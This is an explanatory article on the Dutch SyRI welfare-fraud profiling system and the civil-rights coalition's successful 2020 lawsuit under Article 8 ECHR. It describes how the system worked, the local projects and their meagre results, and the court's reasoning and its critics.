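# Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten and the Dutch SyRI welfare-fraud case

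## What is Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten, and why did it take the state to court?

Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten (Civil Rights Protection Platform, "the Platform") is a Dutch network of privacy and civil-rights groups centred on a foundation in Amsterdam. It led the coalition of organisations and individuals that sued the Dutch state over SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or System Risk Indication). The government used this system to link files from several agencies and find people worth investigating for fraud. On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI breached the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

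### The Platform and its participants

The Platform was founded in May 2009. The Humanist Association (Humanistisch Verbond) initiated it, according to *Civil Rights Platform* by Privacy First, a campaigning foundation that participates in the Platform. Privacy First's *Appeal to the Human Rights Board* reports that the founders believed the right to privacy in the Netherlands was in danger of becoming illusory.

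In law the Platform is a foundation (stichting). Dutch foundations have no members, so the groups around it call themselves participants. The best snapshot of them comes from July 2012, when six organisations and three individuals lent their names to a letter, Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten's *privacy als speerpunt van het College voor de Rechten van de Mens* (2012). The organisations were:

- the Humanist Association;
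- KDVP, which defends the privacy of psychotherapists' clients;
- Meldpunt Misbruik ID-plicht, a hotline about abuse of the duty to show identification;
- Ouders Online, a group for parents;
- Privacy First;
- Vrijbit, a civil-rights association.

The individuals were Jacques Barth, Joyce Hes (an adviser to the Platform) and Kaspar Mengelberg of DeVrijePsych.

Vincent Böhre signed that letter as chair. Ronald Huissen spoke for the Platform when the SyRI case came to court in October 2019, and appears as its secretary in 2021. Tijmen Wisman, who teaches internet law in Amsterdam, later became chair. He joined the foundation's board on 1 January 2021, according to Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's staff page *mr. Tijmen Wisman*.

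### The argument of 2012

The July 2012 letter went to Laurien Koster, chair of the Netherlands' new human rights institute, which was due to open that October. The institute had chosen three priorities: care for the elderly, foreigners, and discrimination in the labour market. The Platform wanted it to add privacy.

The Platform's central complaint was that Dutch politicians responded to every social problem with the same measures: registering more data, linking more files, opening central databases to more officials, cutting back the autonomy of professionals, and relying on preventive checks and profiling. Politicians expected these measures to bring order and safety, but the Platform thought they would increasingly do the opposite. It argued that as the stock of data on each citizen grows, nobody can keep track of the entries that are wrong, out of date or matched to the wrong person.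 More records also mean more leaks and new kinds of identity fraud, so an insecure system directly threatens the people in it. And officials who work from profiles may end up dealing with a citizen's digital "double" instead of the citizen.

The Platform asked the government to weigh each new system against alternatives, including more personal contact and help, though it did not want to go back to paper. It also pointed out that the existing watchdog covered personal data, but hardly anyone in government watched over the privacy of the home or the body.

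The letter contains no figures or worked examples, so it describes a problem without proving that it exists. It was prescient, though. More than a year later, in October 2013, Parliament passed the act that gave SyRI its legal basis, which included file linking, preventive checks and profiling. The institute replied that much remained to be done on privacy and that it would not avoid the subject, but it kept its three priorities.

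### Other campaigns

Two months later, on 20 September 2012, the Platform sent 22 recommendations to Wouter Bos and Henk Kamp, who were leading the talks on a new cabinet. Privacy First's *Recommendations for cabinet formation* (2012) reproduces the list. The Platform asked for an independent privacy impact assessment of every law that might affect privacy, a general right to opt out of data linking (with necessary exceptions), and a power for the data protection authority to impose fines. It wanted biometric registration to be voluntary, and it opposed mobile finger scanners for the police and facial recognition on public cameras.

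Two of the less prominent items on the list bear directly on SyRI. One was a warning against framework laws that leave ministers to fill in the real content later by decree. The SyRI legislation later largely took that form, with an article in an act and a whole chapter in a decree. The other was a call for a constitutional court and an end to the ban on constitutional review. It is unclear how the negotiators received the list. Impact assessments became a legal duty for some data processing in 2018, but through the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the ban on constitutional review was still in place when the SyRI case began.

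The Platform also campaigned and litigated against the compulsory collection and storage of fingerprints under the Passport Act, and ran a medical privacy campaign called Specifieke Toestemming ("specific consent"). Privacy First, itself a participant in the Platform, counts both among the Platform's successes.

In 2021 the Platform campaigned on police and security surveillance. The newspaper NRC had revealed in April that the national counterterrorism coordinator, the NCTV, had for years followed citizens and kept files on them without legal authority. The cabinet responded with a bill to authorise the practice. It had already resigned over the childcare-benefits scandal, in which the authorities had stripped thousands of families of legal protection. The Platform asked the House of Representatives to declare the bill "controversial", which in Dutch politics means shelving it until a new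 government takes office. Huissen argued that the resignation would lose its meaning if the same ministers could proceed with such a bill as usual.

An undated submission, written after the SyRI ruling, concerns the population register. The government wanted to use profiling to find registered addresses that might be wrong. Wisman objected on behalf of Platform Burgerrechten, as the Platform had by then begun to call itself. Such profiling catches honest mistakes as well as fraud, but the draft rules provided for notifying only the municipality of a match, not the resident. A match shows a correlation but not its cause, so Wisman expected many false positives and feared that the resulting lists would become blacklists.

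Apart from its opposition to the WGS, a later data-sharing law, the Platform's last public act with a firm date appears to be the 2021 NCTV letter.

### Why a Dutch court could hear the case

Both houses of parliament had passed the SyRI legislation without a debate, despite objections from the data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on bills. One campaigner told Voeten, for the Erasmus University Rotterdam master's thesis *SyRI*, that the coalition could get no political support in either chamber. Its remaining option was the courts, but two rules restricted challenges there. Article 120 of the Dutch constitution forbids judges to test an act of parliament against the constitution, including its right to privacy, and administrative courts do not hear direct appeals against general regulations. In 2012, the Platform had asked the cabinet negotiators to abolish both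 rules.

The coalition could rely on treaties instead. Under Articles 93 and 94 of the constitution, judges must set aside Dutch legislation that conflicts with a treaty provision that binds everyone, such as Article 8 ECHR. The coalition could therefore go to an ordinary civil court and argue that the state acted unlawfully by applying the SyRI legislation.

SyRI produced risk reports, which were notices that a person or company was worth investigating, and the authorities did not tell people about them unless they asked. People who do not know they have been flagged are unlikely to sue. But Article 3:305a of the Dutch Civil Code allows a foundation or association to sue in the interest of others if its statutes give it that task. In the judgment, published in *NJ 2020/386* with a note by Dommering (2020), the judges described the Platform's constituency as a network of organisations, groups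 and people who want stronger civil rights. The state did not dispute that the Platform could represent them.

Article 8 does not forbid all interference with private life. A court works through these questions:

1. Does the measure interfere with private life? Both sides accepted that SyRI did.
2. Does the interference have a basis in law? The rules must also be clear enough for people to foresee how the authorities may use them.
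3. Does it serve one of the aims listed in Article 8? These include national security, public safety, the prevention of crime and the economic well-being of the country.
4. Is it necessary in a democratic society? The state must show a real need, the intrusion must be in proportion to the aim, and no less intrusive method may be reasonably available. Taken together, the public benefit and the loss of privacy must strike a "fair balance".

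A state that fails at any of the last three steps loses. In the SyRI case it lost at the fourth.

The claimants invoked the GDPR but relied mainly on Article 8, even though the GDPR deals with data in far more detail. The GDPR defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, in particular to analyse or predict things such as economic situation, health, reliability, behaviour or movements. It also bans, with exceptions, fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. But the state could argue that a SyRI risk report was not such a decision, because it only proposed an investigation. The coalition's broader worry was that the EU's member states had written so many exceptions into the GDPR that systems like SyRI could survive it, as the litigators explained in Liberties' *Rights Groups Sue Dutch State for Profiling Citizens*.

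### How the coalition formed

Legal preparations were under way nearly two years before the summons. In May 2016, honours students from Utrecht University presented a study of the SyRI rules to the Public Interest Litigation Project (PILP), according to Civic Space Watch's *NETHERLANDS*. The students examined whether the rules met EU data protection principles and compared Dutch practice with that of other countries, including the United Kingdom and Germany. PILP, which is part of the NJCM, the Dutch lawyers' committee for human rights, set up the proceedings.

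The groups announced their lawsuit on 12 January 2018. Privacy First's *Coalition launches lawsuit against State over risk profiling* names the NJCM, Privacy First, KDVP and the Platform, with the Platform in the lead. Digital Freedom Fund's *The “SyRI” welfare fraud risk-scoring algorithm* instead credits PILP and the Platform jointly, and the judges referred to the claimants collectively by the NJCM's name. PILP probably handled the litigation while the Platform coordinated the groups and the campaign, but the accounts do not specify how they divided the work.

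By the time the coalition served its summons on 27 March 2018, it had been joined by the Landelijke Cliëntenraad, a statutory council in which representatives of benefit claimants consult with the agencies that pay them. The council was therefore the member closest to the people SyRI was meant to check. KDVP had a narrower concern, that data about a person's return to work could be about patients in therapy. The trade union federation FNV joined the case on the coalition's side later in 2018, with the court's permission. One of Voeten's interviewees remarked that privacy organisations have plenty of knowledge but are not built to mobilise people. The FNV was able to do this, and it took the campaign into the streets of Rotterdam.

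Anton Ekker and Douwe Linders of the law firm Deikwijs handled the case, according to PILP-NJCM's *Dutch state sued for risk profiling of citizens*. The Digital Freedom Fund contributed €60,990. Money was otherwise short, and one interviewee told Voeten that the shortage helped, because people who work for a cause without funds are more driven than those on a salary. That claim is hard to assess from a thesis with seven interviews, most with people from the winning side.

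The well-known writers Tommy Wieringa, a novelist, and Maxim Februari, a philosopher and columnist, also became claimants. In Amnesty International's interview *Je moet soms flink tegen de wet aan duwen*, Februari says the idea of adding individual citizens came from Channa Samkalden, a human rights lawyer married to Wieringa. The state objected that neither writer had a case of their own, and the court later agreed.

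Februari's reasons went beyond privacy. He said that somebody has chosen the data that go into the software, so it is not the neutral machine some officials take it for, and that a government that judges people by profile stops judging them as individuals. His most unusual argument was that nobody can openly disobey a rule in an algorithm that no one can read. Women and gay people won their rights partly by breaking unjust laws in the open and making society argue about them. This worry fits self-learning systems better than SyRI, which the responsible state secretary told parliament in December 2018 was not yet self-learning. But SyRI's rules were secret, and people cannot contest a secret rule either.

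### Bij Voorbaat Verdacht

Alongside the lawsuit, the coalition launched a public campaign, Bij Voorbaat Verdacht ("suspect in advance"), at an Amsterdam theatre on 19 January 2018. Ekker and Linders explained the case, and the two writers spoke alongside academics from Leiden and Groningen. The organisers wanted a public debate about government risk profiling in general. They planned freedom-of-information requests, legal and journalistic research, and expert interviews. Their website explained how people could find out whether their names were in SyRI's register of risk reports.

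The information requests showed that the government had used SyRI mainly in low-income neighbourhoods, as AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) notes. But the ministry of social affairs refused to release the data and risk models it had used, arguing that calculating citizens would learn what to avoid when committing fraud. Privacy First's *State sued over risk profiling of citizens* reports that one request produced hardly any information about dozens of past investigations.

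The campaign also aimed at a wider audience. The coalition made an animated film about SyRI and wrote to members of parliament. The FNV built a pond of fake fish with the faces of former politicians who had committed fraud, handed fishing rods to members of parliament, and urged them to go after the big fish instead of people on benefits. Huissen told DutchNews, "SyRI is making ordinary people suspects without reason" (*Privacy groups in court over ministry’s algorithm-based fraud detection system*, 2019).

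The campaigners saw publicity as part of the legal strategy. One asked Voeten what a victory would be worth if nobody cared about the case. Another valued the courtroom because a citizen and the state are formally equal there, even when their means are unequal.

In the summons, the claimants asked that the state publish the risk models from two projects, destroy all the personal data it had collected for SyRI, and stop processing such data. At the hearing on 29 October 2019, they made clear that their main aim was to have the SyRI legislation declared non-binding. One claimant told Voeten that the coalition had expected, at best, an order to adjust the system until it met privacy law, and would have called that a victory too.

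## How did SyRI work, and what happened where it was used?

### Forerunners, 2003–2014

Dutch agencies were linking files to look for welfare fraud about ten years before parliament gave SyRI a legal basis. In 2003 they signed a cooperation agreement on joint "intervention teams", which investigated benefit fraud, tax fraud and illegal employment. A national steering group, the LSI (Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams), oversaw the teams. The ministry of social affairs chaired it, and the tax administration, the benefit agencies, the municipalities, the police and the public prosecutors had seats.

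In 2005 the Waterproof project began checking the living situation of people on social assistance, the Dutch minimum-income benefit, in 65 municipalities. It linked water companies' consumption figures to water boards' household records, presumably because a home using almost no water may be empty and one using a lot may house more people than the claimant declared. The data protection authority criticised the linking. In response, the ministry's investigation service built a separate environment, the "black box", where it linked files and developed risk profiles for the regional teams. That project ended in 2010, according to The Hague District Court.

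Between 2008 and 2014 the teams carried out 160 projects, 22 of which used SyRI or a forerunner. In a letter to the lower house of parliament, the minister of social affairs, Lodewijk Asscher, reported on the 21 that had finished (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid*, 2015). Nineteen followed a "neighbourhood-oriented approach", in which a team checked a number of addresses in one district. Asscher said the aim was to improve living conditions there, which included offering help to people who avoid care. The other two projects concerned a holiday park and undeclared property.

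Asscher's totals add up to about €22.1 million. The results ranged from nothing in the De Riet district of Almelo to about €3 million in one Utrecht project. More than half of the money came from tax assessments and fines, and only a little over a fifth from benefit fraud.

These figures are the best evidence that the technique was useful, but they are weak evidence. Asscher did not report how many people the system flagged or how many of them had done nothing wrong, and there was no comparison with what the same teams would have found without linked files. Some of the money also seems to be an estimate of what the state saved by ending benefits.

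### The legal basis and the data

Parliament amended the SUWI Act with effect from 1 January 2014. Section 64 lets certain agencies form an alliance against fraud and requires them to give each other the data they need. The agencies include the municipalities, the tax administration, the immigration service, the labour inspectorate and two benefit agencies, the UWV and the SVB. Section 65 allowed the minister to process such data in SyRI and issue risk reports. Chapter 5a of the SUWI Decree set out the procedure and listed the permitted data.

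That list had 17 categories, covering a person's work, taxes, fines, property, housing, education funding, pension, debts, benefits, permits and record of complying with the law, as well as any duty to take a civic integration course. The only health information the agencies could use was whether someone had health insurance.

The list was closed, so agencies could not add an eighteenth category. But the Council of State, which had advised on the rules in 2014, found it hard to think of any personal data that fell outside the list. It thought the drafters seemed to have wanted the widest possible reach. The objection seems right, because a category such as "tax data" can hold dozens of facts about one person, and the decree did not specify which of them a project could use.

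### A project from request to risk report

1. **Request.** Two or more agencies asked the minister to apply SyRI. They had to state the aim and duration of the project, the data they would supply, and the indicators and risk model they wanted to use. Each agency judged for itself whether the project needed its data.
2. **Approval.** The LSI gave non-binding advice. The minister decided, and announced the start of the project in the Government Gazette.
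3. **Matching.** The agencies sent their files to the Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities. It replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes, combined the files, and ran them against the risk model.
4. **Decryption.** The Inlichtingenbureau used a key file to turn the codes of the "potential hits" back into names, and passed these to the ministry. It then had four weeks to destroy the project files it still held.
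5. **Analysis.** Staff in the analysis unit of the labour inspectorate examined the hits and decided which ones deserved an investigation. The ministry had to destroy the data on the others within four weeks of the end of the analysis.
6. **Risk report.** The minister sent risk reports to the agencies and entered them in a register for up to two years. The police and prosecutors could not request a project or supply data for one, but they could ask for risk reports.
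7. **Feedback.** The agencies had 20 months from the start of the project to tell the minister what the reports had led to. The inspectorate could then adjust the risk model.

The codes kept anyone at the ministry from seeing the names of people who scored low, but did not hide the names of those who became hits.

### How the scoring worked

The state told the court that a risk model consisted of indicators, links between them and a cut-off point. Each indicator earned a number of points that depended partly on how improbable it was, with rarer indicators earning more. If the total was below the cut-off, there was no hit.

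The example below uses indicators that the government mentioned, but the scores, the people and the cut-off of 8 are invented. It leaves out the links because the state did not explain how they affected the total.

| Indicator | Points (invented) | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives social assistance as a single person but healthcare allowance as part of a couple | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Has a bank account that the tax administration knows about and the municipality does not | 4 | 4 | 0 |
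| Registered several vehicles in a short time | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Has several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **9** | **6** |

A is a potential hit and B is not. An analyst looks at A's file. Perhaps A has just divorced and the allowance does not yet reflect this, and the account belongs to an administrator who manages A's money. If the analyst sees this, A's case goes no further. If not, A becomes the subject of a risk report and will learn of it only by asking or being investigated. With a cut-off of 6, B would also be a potential hit on the same data.

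The example also shows a weakness in scoring by rarity, since an unusual combination of facts is not necessarily suspicious. A good model therefore needs evidence that its indicators are associated with fraud. The state said the inspectorate had validated the model and verified the indicators in practice, but it did not show the court how.

### What stayed secret, and whether SyRI was self-learning

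The public knew the categories of data, the procedure and a few sample indicators. The government kept secret the full list of indicators, their scores, the cut-off and the data used in each project.

The secrecy around SyRI left people guessing about how it worked. Human Rights Watch's *Dutch Ruling a Victory for Rights of the Poor* (2020) describes a program that predicts how likely people are to commit fraud, and Voeten calls SyRI "AI supported". A later Council of State opinion on digitisation associated it with deep learning, a technique in which software finds its own patterns in data.

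The government rejected all this. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2018), Van Ark, the state secretary for social affairs, told parliament that SyRI used "a simple decision tree" to compare existing facts and looked for striking discrepancies. The cabinet added that SyRI was not a tool for predicting whether someone might commit an offence.

SyRI was probably not a self-learning system, although some accounts describe it as one. The court could not check the state's description, but it accepted as a working assumption that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time. It also noted that the legislation allowed the use of deep learning.

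The state's description was not entirely clear either. The state did not explain how a decision tree, which sorts cases through yes-or-no questions, fitted together with a points system, which adds up scores. It denied that SyRI made predictions, and the system may have looked only at present discrepancies, but a notice that someone has "an increased risk" of fraud is still a statement about probability.

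### Five projects and very few results

The ministry launched five projects after SyRI gained its legal basis. According to AlgorithmWatch, the authorities carried out two and cancelled three. The two they carried out were presumably those in Eindhoven and Capelle aan den IJssel, for which the ministry has published reports.

| Project | Outcome | Risk reports | Fraud established through SyRI |
|---|---|---|---|
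| G.A.L.O.P. II, Eindhoven | Apparently completed | Unknown | None, according to de Volkskrant |
| Vulnerable neighbourhoods, Capelle aan den IJssel | Completed | 137 people, leading to 41 addresses | None; no investigations followed |
| Address fraud, Afrikaanderwijk, Rotterdam | Apparently cancelled | Unknown | None known |
| Bloemhof and Hillesluis, Rotterdam | Stopped in July 2019 | Unknown | None known |
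| Schalkwijk, Haarlem | Apparently cancelled | Unknown | None known |

Privacy First says the newspaper de Volkskrant revealed in June 2019 that SyRI had not detected a single fraudster since its introduction. DutchNews.nl (2019) reports more cautiously that it was unclear whether the system had found any fraud. The cautious version is safer for Eindhoven, where even the number of risk reports is missing. Neither version contradicts Asscher's €22.1 million figure, which came from the earlier projects.

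The best records are from Capelle, a town next to Rotterdam, though they are confusing. In October 2018 Buitenweg, a member of parliament for the green party GroenLinks, asked about an article reporting that investigators had examined 113 SyRI risk reports there and found no violation in 62 of them. Van Ark answered that the article had confused two things, because the agencies had selected those 113 files themselves under Section 64, without SyRI. The 55% failure rate that the figures suggest therefore does not apply to SyRI.

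SyRI had separately produced 137 risk reports on individuals in Capelle, which yielded 41 addresses for the project team. Buitenweg had also asked how many investigations followed. Van Ark gave no number and said the ministry had since destroyed the data, so it could no longer reconstruct the whole procedure.

Two reports, on Capelle and Eindhoven, showed that the number was zero. The ministry released them on 26 June 2019, the day before de Volkskrant published its story. The government's website listed the release as a decision on a freedom-of-information request, although Van Ark said the ministry had acted on its own initiative. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2019), Van Ark called the timing a coincidence. The ministry had consulted the parties involved in October 2018 and could have published the reports that year, but it lost track of the file after staff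 changes.

The Capelle report that the ministry released attributed the zero result to the quality of the signals. Most repeated what was already in the benefit files or the population register, and others were out of date or concerned an account held with an administrator. Van Ark said instead that SyRI had not been applied fully, because some data fields had been filled in wrongly. Both explanations may be true.

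The ministry had also released the wrong version of the report. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2020), Van Ark admitted that the June 2019 document was a draft, and that the final report left out the draft's statement that SyRI had led to no investigations. The ministry could not find out why someone had removed it. It released the final version with Rijksoverheid's *Brief bij antwoorden op Kamervragen over het gebruik van SyRI* (2020), sixteen days after the judgment.

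In October 2019, the Platform accused the ministry of keeping disappointing results quiet, which the ministry denied. Parliament waited more than a year for a figure that the ministry could have supplied in 2018. The record does not show whether the ministry concealed it or was careless.

The Inlichtingenbureau should have destroyed its source files and coded files from Eindhoven and Capelle within four weeks of delivering the hits, but it did so almost a year and a half late. Van Ark said that only authorised staff had access in the meantime.

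### Rotterdam: Bloemhof and Hillesluis

On 25 June 2018 Rotterdam announced that it would use SyRI in Bloemhof and Hillesluis, two districts in the south of the city, and on the Strevelsweg, a nearby street. The city told residents in *Inzet SyRI in Bloemhof en Hillesluis* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2018) that it would combine the data of all households there from that day, and that checks would run from 1 October 2018 to 1 October 2019. If the system found nothing unusual, the data would be deleted within four weeks. If it found an "unexpected combination", a team would investigate the household. Residents who doubted that their data were correct could ask the relevant agency to check or correct them.

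The city also informed residents door to door using a model letter, though the law did not require this. The letter gave them little they could act on. It did not list the data or the indicators, and it described the data as anonymous, which was misleading because the project was meant to turn some of the codes back into names.

The city's notice also didn't explain why it had picked these districts. The most likely reason is that the inspectorate had only one validated risk model, the one for the neighbourhood approach. The state confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. Human Rights Watch (2019) reports that the government also admitted aiming SyRI at neighbourhoods with more residents on welfare, and objects that there was no evidence of more fraud there. The state could reply that it has to check benefits where people receive them, which would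 explain an interest in poor districts but not why these two came first.

Many residents of Hillesluis have a migration background; Voeten puts the share of what Dutch statistics then called non-western immigrants at 71%. Rotterdam BIJ1, a local left-wing party, suspected ethnic profiling. It also claimed in *Suspected in Advance in Bloemhof en Hillesluis* that the council had announced 1,200 house searches, or one for every ten households, but gave no source for the number. Because of the districts chosen, any errors in SyRI would have fallen mostly on poor people and migrants, whatever the city intended.

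The FNV concentrated its street campaign on Hillesluis. Its organisers asked passers-by whether they lived there, and told residents that they were suspects and probably already on a government list of fraudsters. One organiser told Voeten that they wanted to make people angry, because angry people act. The message was effective but exaggerated. SyRI did process every household's data, but only people with a risk report ended up on a list, and a risk report was not a finding of fraud.

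The FNV then held a public meeting to explain SyRI and invited the press. Residents protested, and the city council took up the matter in early 2019. The coalition demonstrated outside city hall, presented a petition, and demanded to know why the city had targeted this neighbourhood and what would happen to the data. According to accounts of the campaign, the FNV did most of the local organising, and it is not clear how much the Platform did itself.

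When the council debated SyRI in July 2019, a majority thought the project could continue, as the FNV (2021) and the Platform later recalled in a letter to council members. Mayor Ahmed Aboutaleb stopped it anyway, less than three months before the checks were due to end.

The letter attributes this to serious doubts about whether the project was lawful. DutchNews.nl quotes a blunter reason, that "it went too far". According to Voeten, Aboutaleb had not known that SyRI was also processing police information and had not given permission for it. That is hard to reconcile with the SyRI legislation, which allowed the police to receive risk reports but not to supply data. Either somebody misunderstood the rules or the project went beyond them. Doubt about the legal basis is the better-supported explanation because Privacy First also gives it, but both accounts come from opponents of SyRI.

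Rotterdam was the first city to withdraw, before the court in The Hague had held its hearing. The protests probably mattered as much as the lawsuit. OpenGlobalRights links the union's campaign to a surge of media attention that summer, and Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* calls Rotterdam the first battle won. But Aboutaleb's decision ended only the Rotterdam project. The SyRI legislation remained in force, and other municipalities could still ask the minister to use SyRI.

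## What did the court decide, and does its reasoning hold?

### The parties and their standing

The coalition served its summons on 27 March 2018, and on 26 September the court let the trade union FNV join on the claimants' side. According to Digital Freedom Fund, this gave the lawyers an extra round of argument, which they used mainly to address the GDPR and automated decisions. The hearing took place on 29 October 2019, and three judges of The Hague District Court ruled on 5 February 2020.

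The Platform, the NJCM, Privacy First and KDVP had standing. The state had objected to KDVP's standing because SyRI could not process medical data, but the judges accepted KDVP's argument about return-to-work data (paragraph 6.13).

The court ruled that the Landelijke Cliëntenraad could not sue, although the state had not objected to it. The council is a consultative body without legal personality, and the judges found no statute that allowed it to sue (6.14). The court also found the claims of the writers Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari inadmissible, because they had not shown any concrete link between their own lives and data in SyRI (6.15). This was hard to show, since the authorities did not tell people when their data was being processed. The FNV stayed in the case but had no claims of its own.

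Dommering observes that this left no individuals in a case about individual privacy. No one who had been the subject of a risk report took part.

### Alston's brief

Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, sent the court a brief as amicus curiae, someone who offers arguments without being a party to the case. Dommering thought this was a first in Dutch proceedings. A New York University project on digital welfare states helped prepare the brief, as the project's director explains in the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Profiling the Poor in the Dutch Welfare State* (2019).

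Alston argued that SyRI appeared to discriminate against poor people and minorities, according to DutchNews.nl's *UN rapporteur criticises Dutch system to identify social security fraud* (2019). The American Society of International Law quotes the brief as warning of "significant potential threats to human rights, in particular for the poorest in society".

In a report to the UN that same month, Alston argued more broadly that governments present digital welfare systems as neutral and scientific, although the systems can contain values that conflict with human rights. He wanted states to look for technology that improves welfare instead of detecting fraud.

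The judges mentioned Alston once, as a supporter of the coalition's claim that SyRI discriminated and stigmatised (6.92). They accepted that the state had used SyRI only in "problem districts", but held that this need not be disproportionate in every case (6.93). Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius call Alston's brief "probably influential" in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2021). Its influence is hard to verify because the coalition and the FNV made the same argument.

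### Where the state won

Both sides agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but they disagreed about whether there was a "pressing social need" for SyRI. The coalition argued that SyRI had produced no results and that the government should check applications better at the start, instead of investigating people afterwards.

The judges sided with the state (6.76–6.78). They relied on fraud estimates that the coalition had not contested: €153 million in social security fraud, between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud, and €135 million in resulting damage to society. They also held that European case law does not require a state to prove beforehand that a measure works.

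The court's reliance on estimates of fraud is one of the weaker parts of the judgment. The estimates came partly from a 2013 report by the consultancy PwC, and the judges did not specify what period they covered. More importantly, they measure the size of the problem, not SyRI's contribution to solving it. The judges left national authorities some discretion, as the European Court of Human Rights does. Requiring proof of success in advance would make it hard to try anything new, but SyRI was no longer new by 2020, and the ministry had already published reports of two projects that found no fraud.

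### The "special responsibility"

The judges then had to decide whether the SyRI legislation struck a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy. They started from *S. and Marper v United Kingdom*, a 2008 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. British police had kept the fingerprints, cell samples and DNA profiles of two people who had not been convicted. The European Court found that this violated Article 8, and held that a state claiming "a pioneer role" in new technology bears a special responsibility for striking the right balance.

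The Hague judges admitted that the comparison was imperfect, because the Netherlands did not claim to be a pioneer with SyRI and the British case concerned keeping DNA profiles indefinitely. They applied the principle anyway (6.84). Technology was developing fast, they reasoned, and people could hardly gauge how an instrument like SyRI affected their private lives, so the legislator had to provide sufficient safeguards (6.85).

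This extends the European Court's sentence well beyond its wording. Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021), in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, read it as setting a higher standard for governments that introduce such technology. The outcome probably did not depend on this extension, because *S. and Marper* also requires clear rules and minimum safeguards against abuse, whether or not a state claims to be a pioneer.

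### Why the state lost

The judges gave the state credit for several safeguards, including the closed list of data, the use of codes, the retention periods and the duty of confidentiality (6.81). They found these insufficient for reasons that they weighed together:

- **Secrecy.** The legislation did not show which facts could justify a finding of increased risk, how the risk model worked or how the inspectorate had validated it (6.87–6.90). A person with a risk report could therefore hardly mount a defence. People without one could not check whether the authorities had used their data properly either.
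- **No notice.** The state had no duty to tell people that it had processed their data or issued a risk report about them (6.54, 6.65).
- **No independent review beforehand.** Each agency judged only whether its own files were necessary. Nobody independent assessed the full combination of files before the minister approved a project (6.99). The steering group LSI could not fill that gap, because it only advised and its members had an interest in catching fraud. The labour inspectorate sat on the LSI, could take part in a project and also analysed the hits (6.101).
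- **No impact assessment per project.** The state said that it had assessed the legislation as a whole. The judges replied that this assessment predated the GDPR, and that the state had not explained why five projects could not each have one (6.105).

The missing assessments mattered least to the decision. Appelman and colleagues point out that the judges criticised their absence but did not find a violation on that ground alone.

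The judges found a risk that SyRI would make connections based on bias, such as bias about lower socio-economic status or an immigration background (6.93), though they did not find that it had discriminated against anyone. They could not tell whether the state had sufficiently neutralised that risk, because they could not see the indicators or the model. The inspectorate's human check did not reassure them, since its method was secret too (6.94).

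The court held that using risk profiles for supervision was not in itself contrary to Article 8 (6.102). The state had cited earlier judgments in which the Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for social security, accepted linking files to select people for inspection. The judges distinguished SyRI from those cases, which involved limited data and profiles justified by objective criteria.

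### What the coalition obtained

The coalition won one of its nine claims, and that one only in part.

| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Declarations that the legislation and the data processing were unlawful (three claims) | Dismissed; the claimants no longer had a separate interest in them |
| Removal of the legislation's binding effect | Granted for Section 65 of the SUWI Act and Chapter 5a of the SUWI Decree; refused for Section 64 |
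| Declaration that the tax administration broke its duty of confidentiality | Dismissed |
| Disclosure of the risk models used in Eindhoven and Capelle | Dismissed; the claimants could go to the administrative courts |
| Declaration that the Inlichtingenbureau lacked a required data-processing agreement | Dismissed |
| Ban on processing personal data in SyRI | Not assessed; the judges treated it as the two writers' claim |
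| Destruction of all personal data collected for SyRI | Dismissed as too general and too dependent on individual circumstances |

The court ruled that Section 65 and Chapter 5a have no binding effect, but only for the four organisations and the people they represent (7.2). In practice this limit excluded hardly anyone, because Privacy First represents all citizens of the Netherlands. The court left Section 64 in force because it covers data exchange to combat fraud in general, not SyRI specifically (6.110).

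The judges removed SyRI's legal basis, so the ministry could not lawfully keep using it. They did not order the state to stop, although ASIL reports that they did.

### The GDPR inside Article 8

Legal scholars have mostly welcomed the result but disagree about the court's reasoning. The judges used three GDPR principles to interpret Article 8: transparency, purpose limitation (using data only for specified purposes) and data minimisation (using no more data than necessary). They found a violation of Article 8 and so did not decide whether SyRI breached the GDPR itself (6.107).

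Dommering calls this circular. The ECHR sets the minimum protection under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter may offer more, and does so through a separate right to data protection, which the GDPR elaborates. That extra protection does not automatically become part of the ECHR, which belongs to a different legal order. Dommering thinks the judges should also have declared a breach of the Charter and of the GDPR principles. Appelman and colleagues agree that the judges did not justify this step, and suggest that they could have applied the GDPR alongside Article 8.

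Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius find the approach slightly odd but see no major problem with it. They identify a mistake in paragraph 6.41, where the judges assumed that the ECHR protects personal data at least as well as the GDPR principles do. The ECHR gives such data less protection. For example, data protection law covers a phone book because it contains personal data, but being listed in one does not necessarily interfere with private life.

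The court may have taken this route for several reasons. The coalition had built its case on Article 8, and a human right carries more weight with the public than a technical regulation. Police investigations fall outside the GDPR, which might have led to a dispute about its scope. Applying the GDPR directly might also have required the court to put questions to the EU Court of Justice first. The state had not argued that the principles were irrelevant to Article 8 (6.40).

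The critics seem right about the theory, but their objection does little to undermine the outcome. SyRI was not a borderline case like the phone book, since both sides accepted that it interfered with private life. The European Court of Human Rights has also read several data protection principles into Article 8. The main problem is that the judgment gives little guidance on what the GDPR requires of such a system.

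### The legality test

The judges did not decide whether the SyRI legislation was accessible and foreseeable enough to serve as a basis in law, because the legislation failed the necessity test anyway (6.72). They followed *S. and Marper*, in which the European Court of Human Rights had done the same.

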